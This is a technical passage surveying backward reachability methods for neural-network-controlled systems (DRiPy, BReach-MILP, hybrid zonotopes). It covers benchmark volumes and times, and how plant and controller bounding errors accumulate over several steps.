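The symbolic computation needs more care. For two steps, its unknowns are the earlier state x, the intermediate state x′ and the final state x″. Akinwande and colleagues write the program with both x and x′ in the same domain D, and suggest running the refinement loop on it. This is harmless at first because D is the whole operating domain. After one pass, however, D is a box around the possible values of x, and x′ may lie outside it.

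In the running example, the positive states that reach the target in exactly two steps form the interval [2.367, 2.562], and their intermediate states x′ lie in [1.618, 2]. Suppose we start from D = [0, 3] and the first pass finds [2.367, 2.562] exactly. If the second pass requires x′ to lie in that interval too, the program has no solution, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that no positive state reaches the target in two steps.

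The remedy is to keep a separate domain for each time step and shrink each one using only bounds on the state at that step. Rober and colleagues' symbolic program already has a separate set for each step. Akinwande and colleagues also describe a hybrid version that runs the concrete computation and then uses its box "at each stage", which would be sound if each stage keeps its own box. Their printed algorithm has only one D, so anyone who implements it for several steps should give each step its own.

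### The three benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy on three systems from the ARCH competition, an annual comparison of verification tools. For each system, they trained ReLU controllers of three sizes to imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step.

TORA has four state variables and a time step of 0.1 seconds. Its only nonlinear term is 0.1·sin x₃. The controllers have three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons each.

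The unicycle also has four state variables: two position coordinates, heading and speed. Its time step is 0.2 seconds. The controllers have one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons.

The attitude benchmark has six state variables, three for an aircraft's orientation and three for its rotation rates, and a time step of 0.1 seconds. Its controllers have three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons each. The plant's equations multiply rotation rates by the sum of the squared orientation variables, and these products are much smaller near the target than at the edge of the domain. In one corner, a single step changes an orientation variable by 68, although the domain is only 14 wide. Bounds that cover such corners will be loose near the target, so this plant should benefit most from a smaller domain.

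All the runs went back five steps symbolically from the set the system must avoid. The control limits for the baseline, HyBReach-MILP, came from a parameter search.

| Benchmark and neurons per layer | HyBReach-MILP, seconds | DRiPy with refinement, seconds | HyBReach-MILP, volume | DRiPy with refinement, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 50 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.144 | 0.0416 |
| TORA, 100 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.139 | 0.0411 |
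| TORA, 200 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 0.144 | 0.0416 |
| Unicycle, 250 | 5,501 | 1,898 | 1,840 | 40 |
| Unicycle, 500 | 4,981 | 125 | 1,700 | 42 |
| Unicycle, 1,000 | 4,740 | 1,611 | 1,820 | 42 |
| Attitude, 32 | 1,872 | 1,166 | 373,000 | 125 |
| Attitude, 64 | 1,903 | 1,060 | 373,000 | 125 |
| Attitude, 128 | 2,257 | 627 | 373,000 | 125 |

Refinement reduced DRiPy's volumes about fourfold on TORA and the unicycle and about 200-fold on the attitude benchmark.

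It also took much longer than a single pass. On the smallest unicycle controller, the time rose from 61 seconds to 1,898. The loop could run at most ten times, so the average pass took at least three times as long as the unrefined run, which shows that a smaller domain doesn't always make the program easier to solve.

### How much the volumes tell us

A volume means little on its own, so it helps to set it beside the volumes of the operating domain and the target:

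| | TORA | Unicycle | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the domain | 3,617 | 7,238 | 592,704 |
| Volume of the target | 0.0256 | 4.02 | 0.000432 |
| HyBReach-MILP, share of domain | 0.004% | 25% | 63% |
| DRiPy with refinement, share of domain | 0.001% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| DRiPy with refinement, multiple of target | 1.6 | 10 | 290,000 |

On the attitude benchmark, refinement turned a nearly useless set into one that excludes almost the whole domain. The refined set still has about 290,000 times the volume of the target, but volume ratios exaggerate differences in width because they multiply them across six dimensions. Along each axis, the refined box is on average about eight times as wide as the target and about a quarter as wide as HyBReach-MILP's box.

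We cannot tell from these figures how loose the refined set is, because nobody has reported the volume of the true backward set. The true set may itself be much larger than the target, since a controller that brings states closer together over time makes the backward set spread out. If the true set filled the attitude box and no two states shared a successor, the loop would have to shrink volumes about twelvefold in each step of a tenth of a second. That seems like a lot, so most of the box is probably empty, but the published numbers cannot confirm it. Even the smallest possible box would be mostly empty if the true set were long, thin and diagonal.

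Rober and colleagues deal with this in their linear experiments by simulating many states, drawing the tightest rectangle around those that reach the target, and comparing it with the computed box. For the attitude benchmark, sampling the whole domain would be impractical, because if the true set had the same volume as the target, only about one sample in 1.4 billion would hit it. Within the refined box, one sample in 290,000 would hit it, so ten million simulations should find about 35 such states.

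For the unicycle, the printed domain limits the speed to 1 in either direction, so the car can move at most one unit in five steps of 0.2 seconds. The obstacle extends 0.2 from the origin, so to reach it the car must start within 1.2 of the origin along each axis. With every heading and speed allowed, this simple calculation gives a box of volume 72. DRiPy's set is smaller with refinement (40) but larger without it (151), and HyBReach-MILP's is about 25 times as large as the box. However, the printed domain may contain an error. The benchmark's cars start at a speed of about 1.5, which is outside the domain, so a backward set computed over it would not apply to them.

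The comparison with HyBReach-MILP has two further weaknesses. First, because of timeouts, HyBReach-MILP's volumes on the unicycle and attitude benchmarks reflect what the method can compute within the time limit, not how tight its plant bounds are. Second, on the attitude benchmark, the team set OVERT's parameter N to 1 instead of 2 because HyBReach-MILP otherwise timed out. The smaller N also made its plant bounds coarser. No one ran the refinement loop around OVERT's rewriting, an experiment that would have separated the benefit of refinement from that of polyhedral enclosures.

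Every TORA run finished within seconds, without timeouts, but the refined volume is hard to explain. Even if we replaced the sine with the trivial range from −1 to 1, the slack would be only 0.02 per step, in one coordinate. The MILP encodes the ReLU network exactly, so tighter plant bounds should account for only a small part of the fourfold reduction. The rest may come from sharing a domain between time steps, which could cut off real trajectories, or from some looseness in the unrefined program that the paper doesn't describe. Simulating states from the unrefined box would help settle the question. If any state outside the refined box reaches the target in five steps, the refined set is wrong. Until someone runs this check, the unrefined volumes are the safer guide to what DRiPy achieves over several steps.

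## Representing backward sets as hybrid zonotopes

In the running example, BReach-MILP's constraints excluded every state between −0.5 and 0.5, but the reported box included them all. A hybrid zonotope keeps these states excluded because it stores the constraints themselves as the set.

### Zonotopes, constraints and binary factors

A zonotope is the set of points

x = c + Gξ, with every ξᵢ between −1 and 1

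The vector c is the centre, the columns of G are the generators, and the numbers ξᵢ are the factors. In two dimensions, the centre (0, 0) and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square with corners at (±1, ±1). Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

A constrained zonotope adds linear equations Aξ = b, which can break the symmetry. For example, we can give the square a third factor ξ₃ with a zero generator and require ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −1. Since ξ₃ is at least −1, ξ₁ + ξ₂ is at most 0. This cuts the square along a diagonal and leaves the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

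Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, add binary factors s, each equal to −1 or 1:

x = c + Gξ + G′s, with Aξ + A′s = b

The triangle becomes a hybrid zonotope if we add one binary factor s with the generator (3, 0) and change the constraint to ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = s. When s = −1, the constraint is unchanged and the generator moves the triangle three units left. When s = 1, the constraint keeps the other half of the square, ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≥ 0, and the generator moves it three units right. The hybrid zonotope is the union of these two triangles.

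A hybrid zonotope with n binary factors can have up to 2ⁿ pieces. Bird and colleagues give an example with three binary factors that consists of eight identical hexagons. Adding one constraint on all the factors leaves three hexagons and four triangles, and the eighth combination of binary values has no solution.

One such set can hold both intervals of the running example's exact backprojection set:

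x = 0.293 + 1.5s + 0.191ξ₁ + 0.016ξ₂, with ξ₂ + ξ₃ = 1 + s

When s = −1, ξ₂ can take any value because ξ₃ offsets it, and x covers [−1.414, −1]. When s = 1, both ξ₂ and ξ₃ must equal 1, and x covers [1.618, 2]. The state 0 is in neither interval, so the analyst can certify it as safe. If s could take any value between −1 and 1, the set would become the hull, [−1.414, 2].

### How BReachNonlin-HZ builds the set

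BReachNonlin-HZ, the 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues for nonlinear plants, combines three hybrid zonotopes: the controller's graph, which contains pairs (x, u); an envelope of the plant's graph, which contains triples (x, u, y), where y is the next state; and the target, which contains values of y.

The controller's graph is exact for a ReLU network. For the running example's neuron, with inputs from −2 to 3, the graph is

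input = 1.5 − s − ξ₁ − 1.5ξ₂

output = 1.5 − 1.5ξ₂

with ξ₁ + ξ₃ = 1 − s and ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 1 + s. When s = 1, ξ₂ must be 1, so the output is 0 and the input ranges from −2 to 0. When s = −1, ξ₁ must be 1, and the input and output are equal. In a network, each neuron adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three constraints, the third of which links it to the previous layer. Leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs instead of zero, also have exact graphs. Smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid don't, so the method encloses each one in a chain of polygons.

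The outer set consists of every x for which some u and y satisfy

(x, u) ∈ controller's graph, (x, u, y) ∈ plant's envelope, y ∈ target

Zhang and colleagues write this set in closed form. They put the factors of all three sets into one list, keep all the existing constraints, and add equations that set the two copies of (x, u) equal and the two copies of y equal. With n state variables and m inputs, this adds 2n + m equations. If the plant has the form g(x) + Bu, the envelope can leave out u, and only 2n equations are needed. The computation only arranges matrices and requires no solver.

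In the running example, suppose we split the plant's bounds at 0 and use one binary factor for each piece. With the neuron's factor, there are eight combinations, six of which have no solution. Four of these select both plant pieces or neither. In the other two, the neuron's state and the plant piece are both possible only at x = 0, which misses the target. The remaining two combinations give the intervals [−1.5, −0.5] and [0.5, 2.125], which the method keeps separate.

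To cover several steps, the method uses each outer set as the next target without simplifying it. The constraints from all the steps accumulate, so the result is equivalent to a symbolic computation, even though the method builds it one step at a time.

### Two envelopes for the plant

Zhang and colleagues try two ways to enclose a nonlinear function of one variable. One is OVERT, with the upper and lower bounds sharing the same breakpoints. The other is a special-ordered-set approximation that joins neighbouring points on the function's graph with chords. The chords alone don't bound the function, so the method finds the largest error δ on the domain and allows the value to differ from the chord by up to δ in either direction.

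For N breakpoints, the two envelopes need:

| | Special ordered set | OVERT | Special ordered set, N = 10 | OVERT, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous generators | 2N + 2 | 4N − 4 | 22 | 36 |
| Binary generators | N − 1 | N − 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Constraints | N + 4 | 2N | 14 | 20 |

OVERT's envelope is larger because it stores an upper and a lower value at each interior breakpoint. The bounds meet at the two ends, so there are 2N − 2 corners. The conversion in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* uses two continuous generators per corner, one binary generator per polygon, and two more constraints than corners.

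Zhang and colleagues point out that OVERT is usually tighter because its slack varies with the function, while the special-ordered-set error bound δ is the same everywhere. Part of this difference is avoidable. For x² with ten breakpoints on an interval of width w, the special-ordered-set slack is w²/162 and OVERT's largest slack is w²/256. But x² never rises above its chords, so the upper half of the special-ordered-set allowance is unnecessary. Removing it reduces the slack to w²/324, making the approximation tighter than OVERT's while still using fewer generators. The functional-decomposition paper allows different errors above and below the chords, so this change fits the framework.

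That paper also handles products without logarithms, using the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

This needs bounds on only two squares, and the factors can have any sign. If we rescale x and y so their ranges have the same width, bounding each square with one piece, using a chord and a midpoint tangent, gives the same maximum slack as a McCormick envelope over the whole range. Using m pieces per square, or 2m in total, divides the slack by m². McCormick envelopes need m² cells for the same reduction.

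### Refinement

Like DRiPy, BReachNonlin-HZ can bound the plant again over smaller domains and repeat the computation:

1. Compute the outer sets for all time steps.
2. For each time step, find the range of every state or input variable that appears in a nonlinear term, using one MILP for the minimum and one for the maximum.
3. Bound the plant again over those ranges and recompute all the outer sets.

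The algorithm keeps a separate domain for each time step, which DRiPy's printed version does not.

Refinement doesn't increase the number of generators, because each new envelope has the same number of breakpoints as the old one. The extra computation comes from building the new envelopes and solving the MILPs. Variables that enter the plant linearly need no MILPs, since narrowing their ranges wouldn't tighten the envelope.

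The refined domain is still a box, even though the outer set is not. If the set has a wide gap, as in the running example, most evenly spaced breakpoints fall where there are no relevant states, so splitting the domain still helps.

### The Duffing oscillator experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a discretised Duffing oscillator, a spring-like system with a cubic force:

next x₁ = x₁ + 0.3x₂

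next x₂ = 0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3u

The operating domain is [−2, 1.1] for x₁ and [−2, 3] for x₂. The input is between 0 and 5, and the target is [0.95, 1.05] in both coordinates. The first controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of ten and five neurons, trained to imitate an existing control rule. The plant's only nonlinear term is x₁³, which the team enclosed using ten breakpoints.

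They estimated the true backward sets by simulating a uniform grid of states and keeping those that reached the target. The computed sets contained these states, and OVERT gave tighter sets than the special-ordered-set approximation. To measure looseness, they divided the excess volume of each computed set by its total volume, so an error of 0.5 means that half the set is excess. For the five-step set, this error stopped falling after one round of refinement, but the computing time kept growing almost linearly with the number of rounds.

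The equations help explain why one round has such a large effect. If the ten breakpoints are evenly spaced over [−2, 1.1], the largest chord error in x₁³ is about 0.163, near x₁ = −2. The special-ordered-set method applies this error everywhere, which gives a slack of 0.098 in the next x₂, almost the width of the target. But the first equation is linear and x₂ is at most 3, so a state can reach the target in one step only if x₁ is at least 0.05. Over [0.05, 1.1], the same number of breakpoints gives a slack of about 0.006.

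The computed sets also include only states inside the chosen domain. For example, an input of 4.8 moves the system from x₁ = 1.15 and x₂ = −0.4 into the target. This state is just outside the domain, so the sets would leave it out even if the controller applied that input.

The second controller uses tanh and has two hidden layers of five neurons. OVERT encloses each tanh using seven breakpoints. The outer sets again contained every sampled state, and refining them more than once did not improve them further. The algorithm builds the controller's graph once, over the whole domain, so refinement cannot reduce the slack in the tanh enclosures.

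### What the solver still has to do

The sets' description grows linearly with the number of steps, and the team confirmed this over eight steps. In the ReLU experiment, the 15 neurons and nine plant pieces add 24 binary factors per step, or 192 after eight steps, not counting any layers that clip the controller's output. The tanh controller has fewer neurons but needs six binary factors for each, so the total is 69 per step.

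A hybrid zonotope is quick to write down, but checking whether it is empty requires solving a MILP to find factors that satisfy its constraints. Checking whether an outer set intersects the starting region is the same problem with the starting region's constraints added. This takes one MILP per time step, while a box needs two per coordinate. However, the MILP for step k contains the binary factors from all k steps, so it can become much slower to solve as k grows.

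In their earlier paper on linear plants, Zhang and colleagues computed the exact sets for five steps of a double integrator with a 15-neuron controller in 0.045 seconds, and solved the MILPs for the safety check in 0.639 seconds. For a ground robot with four state variables, the times were 0.012 and 0.745 seconds. The check took most of the time in both examples, so a fair comparison with other methods has to include it.

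The neuron bounds also affect solve time. The double-integrator experiment used the same wide range, −400 to 400, for every neuron, so even neurons that can never change state have a binary factor.

### Comparisons with boxes, and later work

The double-integrator experiment compares hybrid zonotopes with two box-based methods, BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, which Rober and colleagues developed for linear plants. BReach-LP took 1.23 seconds to compute its sets, and ReBReach-LP took 11.7 seconds. Both raised a false alarm because their boxes overlapped the starting region, while the hybrid zonotopes proved the system safe. These times are only roughly comparable with the hybrid zonotope method's because one team used MATLAB and the other Python.

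For nonlinear plants, no published experiment appears to make such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues say they know of no other set-propagation method that could handle their Duffing system, but they could have run BReach-MILP on it, since OVERT can bound a cubic term. Akinwande and colleagues did not include hybrid zonotopes in their comparison, which covered plants with up to six state variables. Both BReachNonlin-HZ experiments use the same two-dimensional plant. Hybrid zonotopes are a good choice when a small system's backward set is disconnected or strongly non-convex, but there is little evidence of how they perform on larger nonlinear plants. Analysts can try them with *zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox.

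Later work extends the representation. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) introduces a set representation that can describe the reachable sets of some nonlinear systems exactly. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) uses constrained zonotopes to compute inner sets for nonlinear plants.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) addresses the growing number of binary factors. The method first bounds each neuron's input to find the neurons that can change state. The analyst then limits the number of binary factors for these neurons. The method ranks them by the area of the triangle that encloses the ReLU's graph, which is −αβ/2 for inputs between α and β. For the running example's neuron, this area is 3. Neurons with the largest triangles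 keep their exact graphs, and triangles replace the graphs of the others. The outer set is valid at any limit and never grows as the limit rises.

This method models the plant as a ReLU network too, a recurrent one that carries information from one time step to the next. The backward sets can then be exact, but only for the network model. If the real plant differs from the model, an analyst needs a proven bound on the difference before using these sets to certify the real system.

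## How plant error and controller error combine

An outer set can be larger than the true backprojection set because the plant's bounds are loose, because the controller's bounds are loose, or because the method has replaced the set's true shape with a simpler one, usually a box. These errors have different remedies, so an analyst whose proof has failed needs to know which error is responsible. For example, bounding the plant with more pieces will not help if the excess comes from drawing a box around two distant intervals.

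Backward methods differ in which of these errors they introduce:

| Method | Plant slack | Controller slack | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes, linear plant, ReLU network | None | None | None |
| BReach-LP, linear plant | None | Yes | Yes |
| BReach-MILP or DRiPy, ReLU network | Yes | None if the solver finishes | Yes |
| BReachNonlin-HZ, ReLU network | Yes | None | None |
| BReachNonlin-HZ, tanh network | Yes | Yes | None |

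Only Zhang and colleagues' method for linear plants avoids all three, and it can do so only because the plant is linear.

### Where controller slack comes from

A MILP can encode a ReLU network exactly, so Rober and colleagues list only the plant's bounds and the boxes as sources of error in BReach-MILP. Encoding the network still adds binary variables and increases solve time. The controller also contributes error when the network has smooth activations, when the method encloses the network between affine functions, or when the solver stops early.

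Sidrane and colleagues tried smooth activations in a forward analysis of a pendulum whose controller had one layer of 25 tanh units. They bounded each unit as they did the plant's nonlinear terms, and the computed sets stayed close to simulated trajectories. But they deliberately chose a small network, and they do not expect the approach to scale as well as it does with ReLUs.

In a deeper network, slack accumulates from layer to layer. Suppose a controller has two layers of five tanh units, every weight has size 0.5, and each unit's bounds have a slack of 0.02. The input to a second-layer unit then has a slack of up to 5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the unit's output has a slack of up to 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The control input is a weighted sum of five such outputs, so its slack can reach 5 × 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.175. The Duffing oscillator multiplies its input by 0.3,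 so the slack in the next state could reach 0.053, about half the width of the target in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### The error within one step

Fix a state x. Suppose the controller's bounds allow a range of inputs of width s_c, and for each of these inputs the plant's bounds allow next states from p₋(x, u) to p₊(x, u), a range of width at most s_p. Take any two allowed next states y and y′, with inputs u and u′. Then

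y − y′ ≤ p₊(x, u) − p₋(x, u′)

= [p₊(x, u) − p₋(x, u)] + [p₋(x, u) − p₋(x, u′)]

≤ s_p + L·s_c

where L is the steepest slope of the plant's lower bound with respect to the input. The total slack is therefore at most the plant slack plus the controller slack times the plant's sensitivity to control. If there are several control inputs, each adds its own slope times its own slack.

This is a derivation, not a published measurement, but it has the same form as Glunt and colleagues' rule for composed functions, with the controller as the inner function and the plant as the outer one. Their rule also uses the slope of the approximation. They show that for chords, one can instead use the steepest slope of the original function, which is easier to find and always large enough for the bound to hold. This loosens the bound only slightly. When they approximated (sin(1/x))² with a tolerance of 0.01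 at each of its three stages, the error bound rose from 0.039 to 0.043.

Such sums are upper limits, and the actual error is often smaller. Glunt and colleagues also approximated the combined strength of four signals that fade with distance, using 163 breakpoints. Their formula bounded the error by 0.445, while the largest actual error was about 0.33. They had used the formula to decide how many breakpoints to give each part of the function. When the same number of breakpoints were spaced evenly, the largest error was about 0.60.

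With a tanh controller, an analyst must similarly divide pieces between the plant and the controller. Suppose m pieces give the plant a slack of a/m², and n pieces give the controller a slack that adds b/n² to the next state. For a fixed total m + n, the combined slack, a/m² + b/n², is smallest when m/n is the cube root of a/b. If a is eight times b, for example, the plant should get only twice as many pieces as the controller.

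### Four versions of the running example

The running example is simple enough to switch each error on separately. Take the part of the domain from −2 to 0.5, with one piece for the plant and the triangle relaxation for the neuron:

−0.75x − 0.281 ≤ 0.5x² ≤ −0.75x + 0.5

−0.1x − 0.2 ≤ u ≤ min(0, −0.5x)

The left end of the outer set is the smallest x whose lowest possible next state is at most 1, the top of the target. The right end is the largest x whose highest possible next state is at least 0.5. Direct calculation gives:

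| What is relaxed | Lowest next state near the left end | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5x² | −1.414 | −1 |
| Controller | 0.5x² − 0.1x − 0.2 | −1.452 | −1 |
| Plant | −0.75x − 0.281 | −1.708 | 0 |
| Both | −0.85x − 0.481 | −1.743 | 0 |

Relaxing the controller moves the left end by 0.038, relaxing the plant moves it by 0.294, and relaxing both moves it by 0.328, slightly less than the 0.332 sum of the separate shifts. The errors in the next state add exactly because the input enters this plant additively, but the shifts in x don't quite add because the relaxed bounds have different slopes.

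The controller's relaxation does not affect the right end of the set. For x ≤ 0, the triangle allows inputs below the true input of 0 but none above it. Slack can therefore overstate the relaxation's effect on the set, because each end depends on only one of the two bounds.

A method that encloses the network between two affine functions loses part of this advantage. CROWN, which Rober and colleagues use for linear plants, is such a method. The triangle bounds the neuron's output h from below with two edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x, but a single affine lower bound can follow only one. With h ≥ 0, the right end stays at −1. With h ≥ x, the largest allowed input becomes −0.5x, which is positive for negative x, and the right end moves to −0.618 even with an exact plant.

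The plant causes more error than the controller here only because its single piece is so coarse. With five equal pieces, the plant's slack would fall from 0.781 to 0.031, while the controller's slack would still reach 0.2 at x = 0. The controller would then cause more error than the plant at the left end.

### How a loose control range increases plant slack

The plant slack, which the one-step formula treats as given, can depend on what the analyst knows about the controller. If the control input appears in a nonlinear term, the plant's bounds have to cover every input the controller might produce, so a wider range of possible inputs makes the bounds looser.

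Plant error and controller error combine most clearly in products. Take the ground robot, whose network chooses both the speed v and the heading θ, and let c = cos θ. The McCormick envelope of v·c has a gap of Δv·Δc/2 at the centre of its domain, where Δv and Δc are the widths of the two ranges. If v varies by 0.5 and c by 0.4 over some region, the gap is 0.1. If loose output bounds make both ranges 1.5 times as wide, the gap grows to 0.225. Encoding the network exactly in a MILP may not remove this extra slack, because it is now in the plant's bounds.

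Sidrane and colleagues suggest several ways to bound the network's output range, including interval arithmetic and linear relaxation. BReach-MILP instead uses the full control limits, even when it bounds the plant again over the backreachable box. An analyst could tighten the second set of plant bounds by first minimising and maximising each network output over that box.

The refinement in BReachNonlin-HZ already narrows the input ranges. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is safe as long as the new ranges contain every true predecessor together with the input the controller gives it. A range that leaves out one of these inputs could remove a dangerous state from the outer set.

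When the control input is added to the plant dynamics, as in the running example, loose bounds on the controller cannot loosen the plant's bounds within a single solve. They can still do so through refinement, by leaving a larger box for the next pass. Loose plant bounds can affect the controller's bounds in the same way, since a larger box leaves more neurons undecided.

In the running example, this feedback helps. The first pass leaves [−1.708, 0] with an exact controller and [−1.743, 0] with a relaxed one. Neither box contains a positive state, so the neuron is inactive throughout both and its relaxation becomes exact. After a second pass, both sets are about 1.01 long, and relaxing the controller makes no meaningful difference.

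### Timeouts as hidden relaxation

When a MILP solver reaches its time limit, its proven bound is the weakest bound among its unfinished subproblems, where some binary variables can still take any value between 0 and 1. A method that encodes the network exactly may therefore return an answer for a partly relaxed network. The answer is still a valid outer set, but it has extra error that readers can't identify from the method's description.

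The plant's binary variables have the same problem. Suppose the solver stops before branching in the running example on [−2, 3], with the plant's bounds split at 0. Relaxing the plant's binary variables replaces the two chords, −x and 1.5x, with 0.5x + 3, the single chord that would apply without the split. At x = 0, the upper bound on 0.5x² rises from 0 to 3. Together with the relaxed neuron, this widens the reported box from [−1.5, 2.125] to [−1.615, 2.271].

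If HyBReach-MILP's solver calls ran one after another, the total times that Akinwande and colleagues report limit how many calls could have reached the 900-second limit. At most six could have timed out in the 5,501 seconds for the smallest unicycle controller, and at most two in the 1,872 seconds for the smallest attitude controller, even though a six-dimensional box has twelve sides. Timeouts therefore probably explain less of the looseness on the attitude benchmark, unless they occurred early and enlarged the domain for all later calls.

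A solver normally reports both a proven bound and the best solution it has found, and the true optimum lies between them. The gap between the two is the most that stopping early can have loosened that side of the box. Sidrane and colleagues found this gap small in their forward experiments. A published result should give the gap for every side, because readers cannot tell from total times and volumes whether a loose box comes from a loose relaxation or an unfinished search.

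### From slack to error in the state

Slack measures uncertainty about the next state. The slope of the closed-loop map f relates slack to what the analyst wants to know, which is how far the edge of the backward set has moved.

Suppose the relaxed next state can be off by at most ε in either direction. At an edge x* of the true set, f(x*) equals an edge b of the target. At the corresponding edge x̂ of the outer set, f(x̂) differs from b by at most ε. The mean value theorem then gives

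|x̂ − x*| ≤ ε/m

where m is the smallest size of the slope of f between the two points. With several state variables, m is the smallest factor by which the map stretches a small displacement in any direction.

The running example with ε = 0.1 fits this rule. The edge at 2, where the map is fairly steep, moves by 0.065 to 2.065, while the edge at −1, where the slope is lower, moves by 0.106 to −0.894.

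Near a point where the slope is zero, the rule gives no useful limit, and the error grows like a square root instead. If f has a minimum at x* with second derivative f″, then f rises by about f″(x − x*)²/2 away from the minimum, and the edge can move by

√(2ε/f″)

For positive x, the running example's map has a minimum of −0.125 at x = 0.5, where f″ = 1. Suppose the target is [−1, −0.125], which only the state 0.5 reaches. With ε = 0.01, the outer set extends 0.141 to either side of that state. Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.0001, shrinks this distance only tenfold, to 0.014.

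Slack can make the outer set nonempty when the true backward reachable set is empty. In the example, no state reaches the target [−1, −0.13], but with ε = 0.01 the outer set is [0.4, 0.6]. An analyst who sees an isolated piece like this should check whether the closed-loop map is nearly flat there before concluding that the controller is at fault.

### How the error grows over several steps

In a concrete computation, the error from one step enlarges the target for the next. If eₖ is the error after k steps back, then

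eₖ = (eₖ₋₁ + ε)/m, with e₀ = 0

which gives

eₖ = ε(1/m + 1/m² + … + 1/mᵏ)

With a slope of 0.5, the successive errors are 2ε, 6ε, 14ε, 30ε and 62ε. These are worst-case derivations for a map with a constant slope, but they show how strongly the result depends on the loop:

| Slope of the closed-loop map | Error at each edge after five steps | Width of the true set, as a multiple of the target's |
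|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62ε | 32 |
| 1 | 5ε | 1 |
| 2 | 0.97ε | 0.03 |

A slope below 1 means that the controller brings states closer together, as a stabilising controller should. Going backward through the same loop spreads the states apart and enlarges the errors. Forward analysis benefits from such a controller, and with a slope of 0.5 its error after five steps is only 1.94ε. This is a reason to use few backward steps in a stabilising loop. FABRIC, by Akinwande and colleagues, already limits them. It joins forward sets from the start to backward sets from the target, and uses forward steps for at least three quarters of the horizon. The reason they give is that backward steps take more computation.

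An error of 62ε is less serious relative to the true set, which is 32 times as wide as the target. With a steep map, by contrast, the error hardly grows but the true set shrinks, so the relative error grows. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the states that reach the target in three steps form the interval [2.733, 2.818], while the relaxed calculation gives [2.638, 2.894]. Neither edge has moved by more than 0.1, but the outer set is three times as long as the true one. After one step, the ratio for the right-hand piece was only 1.4. For a safety proof, the absolute error usually matters more, because the proof depends on whether the outer set touches the starting region.

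Many plants come from differential equations, and their closed-loop slopes approach 1 as the time step δ gets shorter. Suppose the slope is at least 1 − δK, for some constant K that depends on the plant and controller, and the error per step is δs. After a total time τ, the formula gives an error of roughly

(s/K)(e^(Kτ) − 1)

which doesn't depend on the number of steps. Shorter steps don't by themselves make slack accumulate faster. They do give a concrete computation more occasions to draw a box.

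### Concrete, symbolic and hybrid computation

Boxes can cause large errors even when every bound is exact. Suppose the closed loop rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step and the target is an upright square of side 1, centred on the origin. One step back, the true set is a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has a side of 1.41. A concrete computation then rotates this box and draws another around it, with a side of 2, although the true set after two steps is the same as the target. After eight steps, the true set is again the target, but the box has a side of 16 and 256 times the target's area. Sidrane and colleagues discuss this compounding, known as the wrapping effect, in forward analysis.

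A symbolic computation encloses the set in a box only at the end, so in the rotation example it gives the exact answer after two steps. It removes the shape error from the intermediate steps but not the slack. In the one-dimensional calculation with slope 0.5, the sets are already intervals, so a symbolic computation with the same bounds would also have an error of 62ε. A symbolic computation can reduce slack indirectly if the analyst uses its smaller sets as domains for new bounds.

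A symbolic program for five steps contains five copies of the network, so it has five times as many neuron variables as a one-step program. If the solver times out on this larger program, the result includes relaxation error, which offsets some of the reduction in shape error from the symbolic computation.

Hybrid-symbolic computation is a compromise between concrete and symbolic computation that works in blocks of a few steps. For each block, the analyst first computes concrete sets and bounds the plant over each one. A single symbolic program then uses these bounds to cover the whole block, and the box it computes becomes the target for the next block. The concrete sets can be fairly loose because they are used only as domains for the plant's bounds. In the rotation example, nine steps in blocks of three give a box of side 2.8, compared with 22.6 for nine concrete steps.

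In 2022, Rober and colleagues compared concrete and hybrid computation on the nonlinear ground robot, with the hybrid method using a symbolic solve after every third concrete step. They estimated the true sets by simulating 50,000 states drawn uniformly from the domain. Their plots show tighter boxes from the symbolic solves, but they report no volumes or times for this comparison. Both kinds of box became looser further back in time, which they attribute to accumulated error from the concrete steps and to the true sets becoming less rectangular.

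They do give figures for a linear plant, the double integrator. They measured how far the area of each computed box exceeded that of the tightest box around the true set:

| Method | How it treats several steps | Excess area at the final step | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | One step at a time | 24.5 times | 0.86 |
| HyBReach-LP | Constraints for all steps together | 4.7 times | 0.84 |
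| ReBReach-LP | One step at a time, then a second pass with all the constraints | 3.0 times | 1.43 |

Linking the steps reduced the excess about fivefold and took no extra time, partly because the plant is linear and the controller is represented only by affine bounds, so each problem is a linear program with no binary variables. The same change can make a MILP take far longer to solve.

Sidrane and colleagues' forward experiments show this tradeoff. On the pendulum, the concrete sets were too loose to prove the safety property, but the hybrid sets were tight enough. For the larger of the two pendulum controllers, the concrete run took less than four minutes and the hybrid run just under twelve. On adaptive cruise control, the hybrid sets were only modestly tighter, which the team attributes to the closed loop's behaviour.

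If the analyst only needs to know whether the system is safe, even the final box is unnecessary. As in the safety check for hybrid zonotopes, the program can check directly whether any state in the starting region leads into the target. This removes all the shape error, though the plant's bounds still need a domain at each step. On the largest TORA controller in Sidrane and colleagues' tests, such a check took less than nine minutes, while computing the reachable sets took more than 18 hours. But each new starting region requires a new solve, whereas an analyst can compare a stored backward set with any number of starting regions.

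### What the experiments leave unmeasured

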